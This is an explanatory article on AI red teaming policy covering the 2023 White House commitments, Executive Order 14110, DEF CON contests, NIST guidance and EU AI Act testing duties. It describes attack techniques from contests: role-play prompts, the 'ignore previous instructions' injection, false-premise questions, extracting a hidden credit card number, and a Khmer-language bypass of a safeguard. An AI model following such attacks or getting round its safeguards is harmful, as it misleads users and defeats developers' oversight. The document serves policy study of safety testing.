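# Public and government-mandated AI red teaming

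## What AI red teaming means and how it became US policy in 2023

AI red teaming is structured testing in which people try to make an AI system fail or do harm, so that the developer can find and fix its faults. For some years AI companies did this with their own staff and with experts they picked. In 2023 it became public policy in the United States. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would red-team their most powerful new models. In August, with White House backing, thousands of people attacked chatbots in a contest at the DEF CON hacker convention. On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which officially defined AI red teaming. These events did not settle who should do the testing.

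### From break-ins to conversations

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour against a blue team representing the United States. The idea spread to computer security, where an organisation authorises a group of people to attack it as a real intruder would. They agree on limits beforehand, scan for weak points, try to break in by whichever route is easiest, and then show the defenders what they did. It is usually clear whether they got in. The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines a red team as a group that sets out to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" against an enterprise.

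An attack on a language model may involve only conversation, with no need to break into a computer system. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes testers who type ordinary sentences to steer a chatbot past its developer's restrictions. They are looking for bad answers, such as hate speech or a wrong sum stated with confidence.

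Calls for AI developers to run red team exercises predate the chatbots. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended such exercises and defined them as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". The presidential order used almost the same phrase three years later. Anthropic then ran one of the first big exercises on language models, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked 324 US crowdworkers to chat with an assistant and get it to say obnoxious, offensive or harmful things. After each turn, workers saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The exercise produced 38,961 attacks, and the researchers used the workers' choices to train safer models. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack,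 while size made no difference for the other types.

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they thought it too complex and subjective, and let each worker decide what it meant. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the data mostly reflect what a few dozen people thought to try and what they considered harmful.

DeepMind's researchers replaced human attackers with a language model in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). The model wrote test questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, and a classifier identified tens of thousands of offensive replies. OpenAI has used outside testers for its most advanced models since launching the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

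### The commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (Scharre, Depp and Fist, 2023) noted that the list included most of the companies able to build frontier models, the most capable of the time.

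The first of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* is to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The companies undertook to develop a testing regime for every major public release within scope, to draw on "independent domain experts" in doing so, and to disclose their red-teaming procedures publicly. They also agreed to give significant attention to five areas:

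- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop;
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software;
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including control of physical systems;
- a model's capacity to copy itself;
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

The document sets no minimum number of testers or hours, no pass mark, and no procedure for checking that the work took place. A scope clause also narrows the commitments. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. On the day of signing, the promise to red-team new releases covered no model that anyone could use yet. Fist pointed out that a new model only as good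 as GPT-4 would fall outside it too. A company that stayed just behind the leaders could therefore keep releasing models that the promise didn't cover.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the threshold to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best, which makes far more sense for firms not at the frontier. It also loosened the terms, requiring companies to attend to the five areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Apple signed in July 2024.

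### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all sixteen signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each company against evidence it had published itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

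The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The original seven averaged 69% and the September group 45%.

Companies averaged 35% on red teaming, lower than their average across all the commitments. Seven had published evidence of internal red teaming and eight of external red teaming, but only Anthropic and OpenAI could show that their testing covered all the risk areas in the commitment. Six companies, including Inflection, one of the seven original signatories, scored zero on all three indicators.

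A zero here means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues stress that the companies mostly never agreed to publish proof. That excuse is weaker for red teaming than for the security of model files, because the commitments included public disclosure of red-teaming procedures. The researchers also graded each company on its flagship model, so under the scope clause, a July signatory whose flagship never passed the industry frontier could score zero without breaking the letter of its commitment. The high scores can't be credited to the White House either, because a study with no "before" measurement cannot separate what companies did because of the promise from what they would have done anyway. OpenAI, for example, was already using outside testers a year before it signed.

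Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the wording of the commitments. The commitments do not specify how much internal or external red teaming is enough, so neither the companies nor the public can tell when a company has done enough.

### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed NIST to write red-teaming guidelines for developers within 270 days and required some developers to report their test results to the government. Section 3(d) defined red teaming for both purposes. President Trump later revoked the order.

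The order's definition begins by describing AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". The word *structured* excludes a user who finds a bad answer by accident, but it excludes little else because the order sets no minimum. Three employees working through a checklist for an afternoon would qualify, and so would a team of specialists working for six months. The definition covers both vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker can use, and flaws, which can do damage without an attacker.

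The order describes testing that happens "often in a controlled environment". Computer security red teams usually work in live settings. NIST's entry for a red team places it in an operational environment, and its entry for *red team exercise* requires real-world conditions, because security testers want to know how well the live organisation withstands an attack. A controlled setting can still be useful for AI. *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members were then Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes how Anthropic gave biosecurity experts a purpose-built secure interface. The usual monitoring was switched off so that they could ask questions no public product should answer. But in the same document, Microsoft reports that many risks depend on the application built around a model, and that testing the model alone was not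 enough.

Under the definition, red teaming is also often done "in collaboration with developers of AI". Developers can give testers things that outsiders cannot get; Feffer and colleagues found that expert teams sometimes received versions of a model without its safety guardrails. But the developer then decides what the testers see. Because *often* applies to this phrase too, the definition does not exclude people who test without the developer's help. However, the order offers them nothing, which Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, considered a glaring omission.

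In the second sentence of the definition, dedicated red teams using adversarial methods "most often" do the work, so these methods are usual but not required. The sentence also lists what the teams look for: harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. The list opens with "such as", so it is incomplete, and "limitations" could mean nearly any shortcoming. Discriminatory outputs are the item furthest from the security tradition. A chatbot that gives women worse career advice than men has a fault under this definition, even though nobody has attacked it and the company's network is untouched. A red team working to NIST's security definition would have had no reason to look for this fault.

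### Is the term too wide?

Geiger and Chopra concluded that the order had turned red teaming into an umbrella term that arguably also covers penetration testing, bug bounties and automated scanning. Feffer and colleagues called the definition "strikingly vague". They objected that someone who reads that a company has red-teamed its model does not learn which version it tested, against which threats, with what people and resources, or what it did about the results.

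The developers' own examples support this. The Frontier Model Forum conceded a "lack of clarity" about the term "red teaming", then described four exercises that all go by that name but otherwise have little in common.

| System tested | Who attacked | What they looked for | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Chat | Company specialists in law, policy, engineering and security | First any risk at all, then priority areas week by week | More than 20 people on the raw GPT-4 model, more than 50 on the product |
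| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Outside researchers and professionals | Risks in fields from chemistry to education | 41 people |
| DeepMind's Gopher | Another language model | Offensive replies, leaked data, bias against groups | Tens of thousands of offensive replies |
| Anthropic's models | Biosecurity experts | Help with causing biological harm | More than 150 hours over six months |

Red-teaming researchers still often leave harm undefined. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the software that judged the answers. The team then ran eight automated judges on identical replies from Llama-2 and Llama-3. Under one kind of attack, one judge rated Llama-2 more vulnerable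 (4.4% of attacks succeeded, against 1.9% for Llama-3), while another rated it safer (3.5% against 7.7%). A human reader found hardly any difference between the two models.

The gap reported by the first judge was not statistically significant after correction, the models are old and small, and there was only one human reader. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies to that attack, and on which of two attack methods was much stronger. Loose definitions seem to cause problems mainly when a buyer or regulator wants to know which of two similar models is safer.

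The counterargument is that AI can do harm without a break-in. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that traditional red teams worry mainly about harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation, whereas an AI system can also harm its users, for instance their mental health. A definition of red teaming limited to intruders would miss that harm. Geiger and Chopra, despite their worries about the term, welcomed the order's attention to such outcomes. Sinha and colleagues still want AI testers to adopt practices from computer security: written rules of engagement, a realistic adversary, and an orderly way of disclosing what they find.

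The reply makes a good case for testing a wide range of harms, but "we red-teamed it" is still an uninformative statement. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) suggests that red teaming works when everyone can agree that the tester has found a fault, as when a chatbot reveals a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. It suggests that red teaming works badly for contested ideas such as fairness, because the exercise is likely to end in an argument over whether the answer was unfair at all. Discriminatory outputs, the order's boldest addition, are mostly contested in this way. They may well belong in a testing programme, but somebody has to write down beforehand what will count as discrimination.

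Part of the definition has outlasted the order. NIST's glossary still has an entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, taken from the agency's guidance on secure software development for AI. The entry keeps the first sentence of the order's definition word for word but drops the second, which covered adversarial methods and listed faults such as discriminatory outputs. The remaining definition is even less specific than the one Feffer and colleagues complained about.

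Neither the commitments nor the definition settled who should do the red teaming, and there are three main answers. One is that the public should do it, because people from many backgrounds will try things a developer's staff would not think of. Another is that the law should require developers to test their own models, because developers have the fullest access to those models and can fix them. The third is that governments and independent outsiders should do the testing, because a company has reasons to test its own product leniently.

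## The case for public testing, from DEF CON 31 onwards

The organisers of the 2023 red teaming contest at DEF CON objected mainly to companies controlling the testing of their own models. They argued in their transparency report (summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, 2024) that a company testing in private decides what its model should do and then checks its own work, and that the people who will live with the technology have little say in either step. The organisers accepted that some tests must stay closed to protect security and trade secrets, but they wanted outside groups to run tests too, and to give regulators evidence that didn't come from developers alone.

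They also argued that a wider public would notice harms that specialists miss. Austin Carson, whose nonprofit SeedAI co-organised the contest, objected to relying on a small group that "lacks the context of our lives". The quote is from the organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* gives an example from the contest. Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts nonprofit in Tulsa, asked a chatbot about William H. Murray, a politician from Oklahoma's early years as a state. The answer praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his part in passing racist Jim Crow laws. A tester who knew nothing of Oklahoma's history would probably have accepted the answer.

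Some developers agreed with this second argument. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that a company cannot red-team at scale with its own staff and needs people from different backgrounds to "try things from different angles". AI Village, the group of hackers and data scientists that hosted the contest, took a similar view from computer security, that nobody finds every flaw before release and that a large crowd can do better than a few experts.

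A contest can give the public a voice without finding many new faults, and finding faults does not necessarily change who decides what counts as safe. The 2023 event was more successful at involving the public than at finding new faults or changing who makes that decision.

### How the companies came to take part

Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, writes in its *Generative Red Team Recap* that the idea came from the previous year's DEF CON, where he let visitors play with image generators. One visitor typed "good nurses" and got sexual images. Cattell began planning a contest for image models, but the organisers later dropped images because they disturb people far more than text does.

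After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, users began publishing its failures without warning OpenAI first. The companies' lawyers and communications staff saw Cattell's hackers as the same kind of problem. The few companies that had shown interest withdrew, and by the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel the event.

Carson revived the plan. In March he hosted a trial at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, where 30 community college students attacked an openly available model. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy liked the event because it fitted the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which sets out five principles for protecting the public from harmful AI. The companies grew more interested after the trial, but according to CyberScoop they were not convinced until the White House got involved. The White House announced the contest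 on 4 May 2023, and its science office then helped design the challenges.

In the negotiations, the organisers agreed to hide which model belonged to which company and to wait six months after the event before disclosing the findings. "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like," Cattell told CyberScoop. The companies also helped to design the challenges and saw the final report before publication. Staff from Google and Cohere, which both had models in the contest, co-wrote the report. The organisers maintain that they did the analysis independently. Even so, developers kept a large say in defining the tests, which the organisers had complained about.

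### Fifty minutes at a laptop

Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the eight models. Over two and a half days in August 2023, 2,244 people took turns at 156 locked-down laptops. Each person had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible, on a platform built by the data company Scale AI.

In each challenge, participants tried to produce a particular kind of failure, which the organisers matched to one or more of the Blueprint's principles. Getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number came under privacy, for example, and getting it to claim to be human came under notice and explanation. In other challenges, participants tried to get a wrong sum, an invented ocean or mountain range, an excuse for forced child labour, or a harmful answer in another language that the model would not give in English. None of the 21 challenges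 concerned biological or chemical weapons, although these came first in the list of risks in the companies' commitments of July 2023.

Contestants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation, and human judges decided whether to award points. The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

Judging the submissions was difficult. At a rehearsal at Howard University in July, Cattell couldn't grade several of them because he lacked the cultural background. He concluded that one person could do a first sift but that final grades needed more than one. At DEF CON, a contestant got a model to declare that doctors have more value than people in other professions, and submitted this as an example of ranking one group of people above another. Some judges thought the model had praised only the profession's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury, the AI researcher who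 led the challenge design and whose nonprofit Humane Intelligence co-organised the event, thought it had ranked people. Involving more of the public brings in more views of what counts as harm, but judges still have to choose between them.

### What the success rates measure

Contestants held 17,469 conversations with the models, submitted 6,384 and had 2,702 accepted, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. The accepted conversations were 42% of submissions and 15% of all conversations.

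The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, which doesn't match these totals and would require about 5,950 submissions. Perhaps the organisers excluded some ungraded submissions, but their definitions don't mention this. The slides also give an average of 3.82 conversations per person, while the totals give 7.8. The totals look more reliable than the averages because the counts for the 21 challenges add up to exactly 17,469.

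A press account in ITPro Today mistakenly describes the 2,702 as all the submissions. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024), which drew on the final report, gives 2,702 as the number of successful conversations, or 15.5% of the total, which matches the slides. The ITPro Today article is still useful for its success rates by challenge, which the table lists alongside the number of conversations from the slides.

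| What contestants tried to get | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty maths | 1,668 | 76% |
| An invented place | 1,069 | 61% |
| A hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| False information about US law | 435 | 45% |
| Unequal treatment caused by overcorrecting for bias | 191 | 40% |
| A claim that some group is less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

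The 76% figure for sums is the share of claimed successes that the judges accepted, not the share of sums that chatbots got wrong, because contestants submitted only the conversations they believed had worked. A low figure might mean that a model resisted well, or that contestants and judges disagreed about, for example, what counts as an excuse for human rights violations.

The 15% isn't a failure rate for ordinary use either. Contestants were trying to make the models fail, which pushes the figure up. But they were short of time and abandoned many conversations, and the count leaves out any false answer that nobody noticed or submitted, which pushes it down.

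Accounts of the contest also conflict over role play, in which contestants ask the model to act a part. The organisers' summary lists it among the successful strategies, while the ITPro Today article reports that it largely failed. Figures from Axios reconcile the two accounts. Contestants made 2,413 attempts that opened by assigning the model a role, and 9.8% worked. That is roughly 240 successes, enough to notice when reading the winning conversations, even though about nine in ten attempts failed. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known form of prompt injection, failed all 580 times.

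Contestants succeeded much more often with questions that contained a false claim. One asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the global economy. Qatar is not a significant producer, but the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming users' false beliefs. This finding supports public testing, because anyone could cause the same failure by accident.

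### Did the contest find anything new?

Alan Mislove, an official in the White House science office, wrote later that August, while the organisers were still analysing the results, that the event had shown how external red teaming could identify novel risks. Two years later, AI Village conceded in *Generative Red Team 3* that the contest "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws". AI Village's account deserves more weight because it knew the data and had an incentive to present its own event favourably.

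Testing against a list of 21 known failings mostly produces more examples of them, so the format was unlikely to uncover new kinds of failure. AI Village admits that companies found such examples difficult to use at scale. The models also differed, as some companies supplied research versions with little safety training while others supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection. The published conversations don't name the companies, so an outsider can't tell which product revealed the credit card number or whether its developer fixed the problem.

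The contestants also weren't a cross-section of the public. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, about a tenth of the total, but most of the others had chosen to attend a hacker convention. Contestants had 2,350 conversations on the credit card challenge and only 414 on the one about differences between languages, where varied backgrounds should have helped most. The language challenge was rated "expert", which may have put people off.

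Besides finding faults, the organisers wanted to enlarge the community that knows how to evaluate language models, as Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury wrote in the abstract for their DEF CON talk, *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) likewise treats public exercises as a way to raise awareness of how these systems fail and to put communities' concerns at the centre. About 2,500 people queued on the first morning. The contest clearly worked as public education, but educating the public is different from checking whether a model is safe to release.

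### Flaw reports at DEF CON 2024

AI Village set a harder task the following August. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people tested a single model, OLMo, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI develops and publishes openly. Contestants now had to write flaw reports, which document cases of the model behaving outside its stated purpose and scope. They worked from OLMo's model card, which describes what the model is for and how well it performs. The judges asked whether each problem mattered, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the card.

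Because language models give partly random replies, contestants could no longer rely on a single bad answer and had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs (CSET, 2024). The software recorded every prompt and reply, which stopped people from reporting only the attempts that worked. Shea-Blymyer (2024), who won the prize for best single submission, wrote in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that the goal had moved from one-off tricks to major flaws.

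The judges changed the rules during the contest. One security engineer kept submitting jailbreaks, prompts that hide a harmful purpose to get past a model's safeguards, and resented it when the judges rejected them. The judges introduced a $50 payment for an interesting single example, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Contestants could mass-produce single jailbreaks for the smaller sum, so the judges stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. The engineer complained again, then learned to demonstrate general failures and left with $2,350.

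By the end, contestants had filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund, according to McGregor and colleagues. DEF CON Franklin's *DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, the convention's own review for policymakers, gives a slightly higher total of $7,850, paid to 48 people.

Unlike the 2023 contest, this one left a public record of changes. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, and the developers amended the card to rule out that use. The amendment was a modest result, because the organisers had deliberately made the card's claims unachievable, and other documentation that contestants hadn't seen already ruled out legal advice.

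While processing the reports, the judges discovered that the event's setup was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard, the separate filter meant to stop harmful exchanges, flagged one, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, which did not guarantee a refusal. Testing OLMo alone would not have revealed this.

Most reports still concerned ways to bypass the guardrails, as one might expect from hackers. McGregor and colleagues suspect they could judge all 200 reports partly because the contestants had such similar experience. A broader public would send in reports on medicine, law and local customs, and a company would need people who could assess them. The researchers advise developers who cannot judge reports about a particular use to consider prohibiting that use.

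### Can the public test a model that nobody has specified?

After running both events, Cattell wrote in the *Almanack*, in a section headed "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", that public red teaming of an AI model "is not possible". He complained that developers scatter their accounts of what a model is supposed to do, and that the evaluations in those accounts (standard sets of test questions with a way to score the answers) are inadequate. It is hard for testers to prove that a model has broken a rule that nobody has written down.

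Cattell still wanted the public involved. He proposed that developers state their models' intended uses and restrictions, then run permanent disclosure programmes like those software companies use for security holes. He also reported that hackers at the 2024 event had written better evaluations for security topics than the existing ones. His criticism applies equally to private testing, because a company's own red team also needs to know what the model should do.

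For DEF CON 2025, AI Village offered bounties to anyone who could show that an evaluation was incomplete or wrong. The organisers had learned from the previous year's contest that a faulty evaluation can give false assurance about a model. AI Village's programme page lists the announcement of this third event but no results. DEF CON's review of the 2025 convention was at least as critical as the one before. In a summary of the review, the University of Chicago (2026) called global standards for AI red teaming "largely performative" and repeated the review's call for trusted standards bodies outside government.

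Permanent channels for outside reports have begun to appear. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bug bounty for abuse and safety risks, including ones that do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes standard forms for flaw reports and coordination centres for flaws that affect many developers' models. People who can't travel to Las Vegas for a weekend can still use a permanent channel, although the company running it decides which reports to accept.

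### Bigger crowds and other languages

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Gray Swan on a much larger contest. The contest focused on agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, contestants made 1.8 million attempts to trigger 44 harmful behaviours in 22 anonymous models. They succeeded 62,000 times and shared $171,800 in prizes, according to Gray Swan (2025).

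That is a success rate of 3.4%, compared with 15% in 2023, but the difference doesn't show that models had become safer. The tasks, models and units were all different. The 2023 contest counted whole conversations, which averaged about nine messages. Also, someone with a month to keep trying needs only one attempt to work.

NIST values such competitions because real attackers keep inventing new methods and tailoring them to particular defences, which a fixed test cannot do. This is a reason to use persistent and inventive attackers, whether or not they are representative of the public.

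Crowds sometimes fail to break a system. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which 2,000 people emailed an AI assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it leak a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. In the 2023 credit card challenge, by contrast, judges accepted more than half of the submissions. The newer result covers one assistant with explicit instructions against this kind of attack, so it provides little evidence about other systems or other harms.

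Singapore's contests tested the claim about diversity more directly. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran the first with Humane Intelligence in 2024 to address what the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) describes as the mostly Western focus of existing red teaming. IMDA (2026) calls the series the world's first multilingual and multicultural red teaming exercise focused on Asia-Pacific.

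In its early observations from the second contest, in 2026, IMDA reported that getting protected information out of a model took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, while one simple question worked immediately in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. IMDA suggests that because the model was trained on less Khmer, it may not have linked different phrases to the same secret.

One comparison cannot show how often safeguards fail in Khmer, but a team working only in English would have judged this safeguard fairly strong. The organisers of the 2023 contest were right that outsiders can find what specialists miss. In this case, though, finding the weakness depended more on speaking Khmer than on having many testers, and a developer could have hired a Khmer speaker.

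## The case for making developers test

The argument for making developers test is that they have the fullest access to their models, the staff who understand them, and the power to repair faults or hold back a release. If a Khmer speaker hired by a developer finds a weakness, the developer can fix it before the model goes on sale, while a contestant at a hacker convention can only report it.

Testers' access to models varied widely across the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied. Crowd testers had 30 to 50 minutes per task and could only send messages to the model. Two of the company exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Developers who used one language model to attack another usually needed full access to the target model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Companies rarely give outsiders that access.

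Promises may not be enough to make developers use this access well. Careful testing takes time and money, so a company that does it risks falling behind a rival that doesn't. The White House commitments of 2023 produced little public evidence of red teaming. A law can require every company to test and to keep records that a regulator can check. A developer still has reasons to test its own product too gently, so much depends on what the law makes it record and who reads those records. The United States briefly required companies to report their test results, while the EU requires them to do the testing.

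### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of the White House order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center at George Mason University describes as a Cold War-era law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence.

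Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's parameters, how they protected them from theft, and how the model performed in red teaming. NIST was to write guidance for the red teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four topics:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
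- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could replicate itself or spread.

The list is much narrower than the order's own definition of red teaming. It omits discriminatory outputs, which the definition mentions, and chemical and radiological weapons, which the companies had promised to consider three months earlier. Companies also had to report only "any red-team testing" they had conducted on the listed topics, so a company that had run no tests had no results to report.

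The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The Commerce Department could change these thresholds. It surveyed companies in 2024 and that September proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. Companies reported only to the government, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies disclosed or whether any result led officials to act.

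The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). According to CIO Dive, a trade publication, Trump considered the reporting requirement too burdensome and harmful to innovation. Order 14409, issued in 2026, revived federal interest in testing the most advanced models, but the testing is voluntary.

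### What NIST tells testers to do

NIST produced two documents that bear on red teaming. The first, its generative AI profile (AI 600-1, July 2024), lists 12 risks, from help with weapons to confidently invented facts, and suggests actions for managing them. It describes four types of red team:

- members of the public, who bring their own experience and work best in large groups;
- experts in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity;
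- a combination, in which experts might check or rewrite prompts that members of the public have written;
- people working with an AI system, which can cost less than people alone.

The profile recommends choosing between these according to how people will use the system. It also advises organisations to analyse red-teaming results further before basing decisions on them. It sets no minimum effort or pass mark, and companies are free to ignore it.

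The second document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), is closer to what the order had asked for. It advises developers to predict how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, and make sure they can manage it before release. Red teams help measure the risk by trying to get round the model's safeguards. NIST published a first draft in July 2024, at the end of the 270 days the order allowed, and a second on 15 January 2025. Trump revoked the order five days later, so developers never had final guidance on misuse while the reporting duty was in force. A later NIST draft, AI 800-2 (January 2026), covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions scored by software, and doesn't replace advice on how human testers should attack a model.

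NIST tested its generative AI profile in October 2024, in a red teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Virginia. WIRED reported in August 2025 that a few dozen researchers had spent two days attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and had found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. They also found that some of the profile's risk categories were too loosely defined to be useful. NIST never published the report on the exercise. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials feared a clash with the incoming administration. Without the report, companies using the profile lost the chance to learn which parts of it had failed in practice.

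### The duty to test in the EU

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. They must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". Adversarial testing means trying to make the model misbehave, so it is close to red teaming. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders.

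The article doesn't specify who should do the testing. *Recital 114*, in the Act's preamble, mentions adversarial testing "through internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties, so a company could read the Act as allowing it to use only its own staff.

The Code of Practice, which CSET says the Commission released on 10 July 2025, makes that reading harder to defend. Signing is voluntary, but under Article 55 a company that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta, for example, refused to sign but was still bound by the Act.

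The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Testers must put at least as much skill into drawing out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. They must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Some testing must be open-ended, to catch behaviour nobody predicted.

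The Code lists red teaming only as one example of a suitable method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. A signatory that ran only benchmarks would still have trouble complying with the Act, which names adversarial testing.

Before release, the company must send the Commission's AI Office a report with all relevant results, an account of how it ran and scored each test, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It must also justify why it considers the risks acceptable. If they aren't, it may not proceed until it has reduced and reassessed them.

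### When a company can do without outsiders

The Code requires companies to use independent external evaluators in addition to their own testers, with two exceptions. One applies when a company cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

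The second covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences, and must not raise materially different risks. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, illustrates this with Anthropic's Opus, Haiku and Sonnet. If Anthropic showed that Opus was safe and gave Haiku and Sonnet similar safeguards, it would have little left to do for those two models.

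This exception saves companies from repeating work, but it can let them use a model that no outsider has tested under the Code as the standard of safety. A reference model must either have passed the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. A company can use one of these older models if it knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. This weakness matters less as time passes, because a model no more capable than those of mid-2025 is now well behind the frontier.

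After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless the same exception applies. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. Executive Order 14110 had no comparable protection.

### A model between the two thresholds

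Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^13) ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations

The model's training compute of 5 × 10^25 operations is half the US threshold of 10^26. While the order was in force, the company would not have had to report its red-team results for this model, even if they showed that it gave useful help with a biological weapon. The company would have had to report them if the model had been trained mainly on biological data, because 5 × 10^25 is 500 times the threshold for such models.

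The same model was trained with five times the computation set as the EU's threshold. *Article 51*, on the European Commission's website, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk class. The company can contest this, but otherwise it must do and document adversarial testing. If the company already sells a stronger model that has passed the full assessment, it may be able to skip the outside evaluators.

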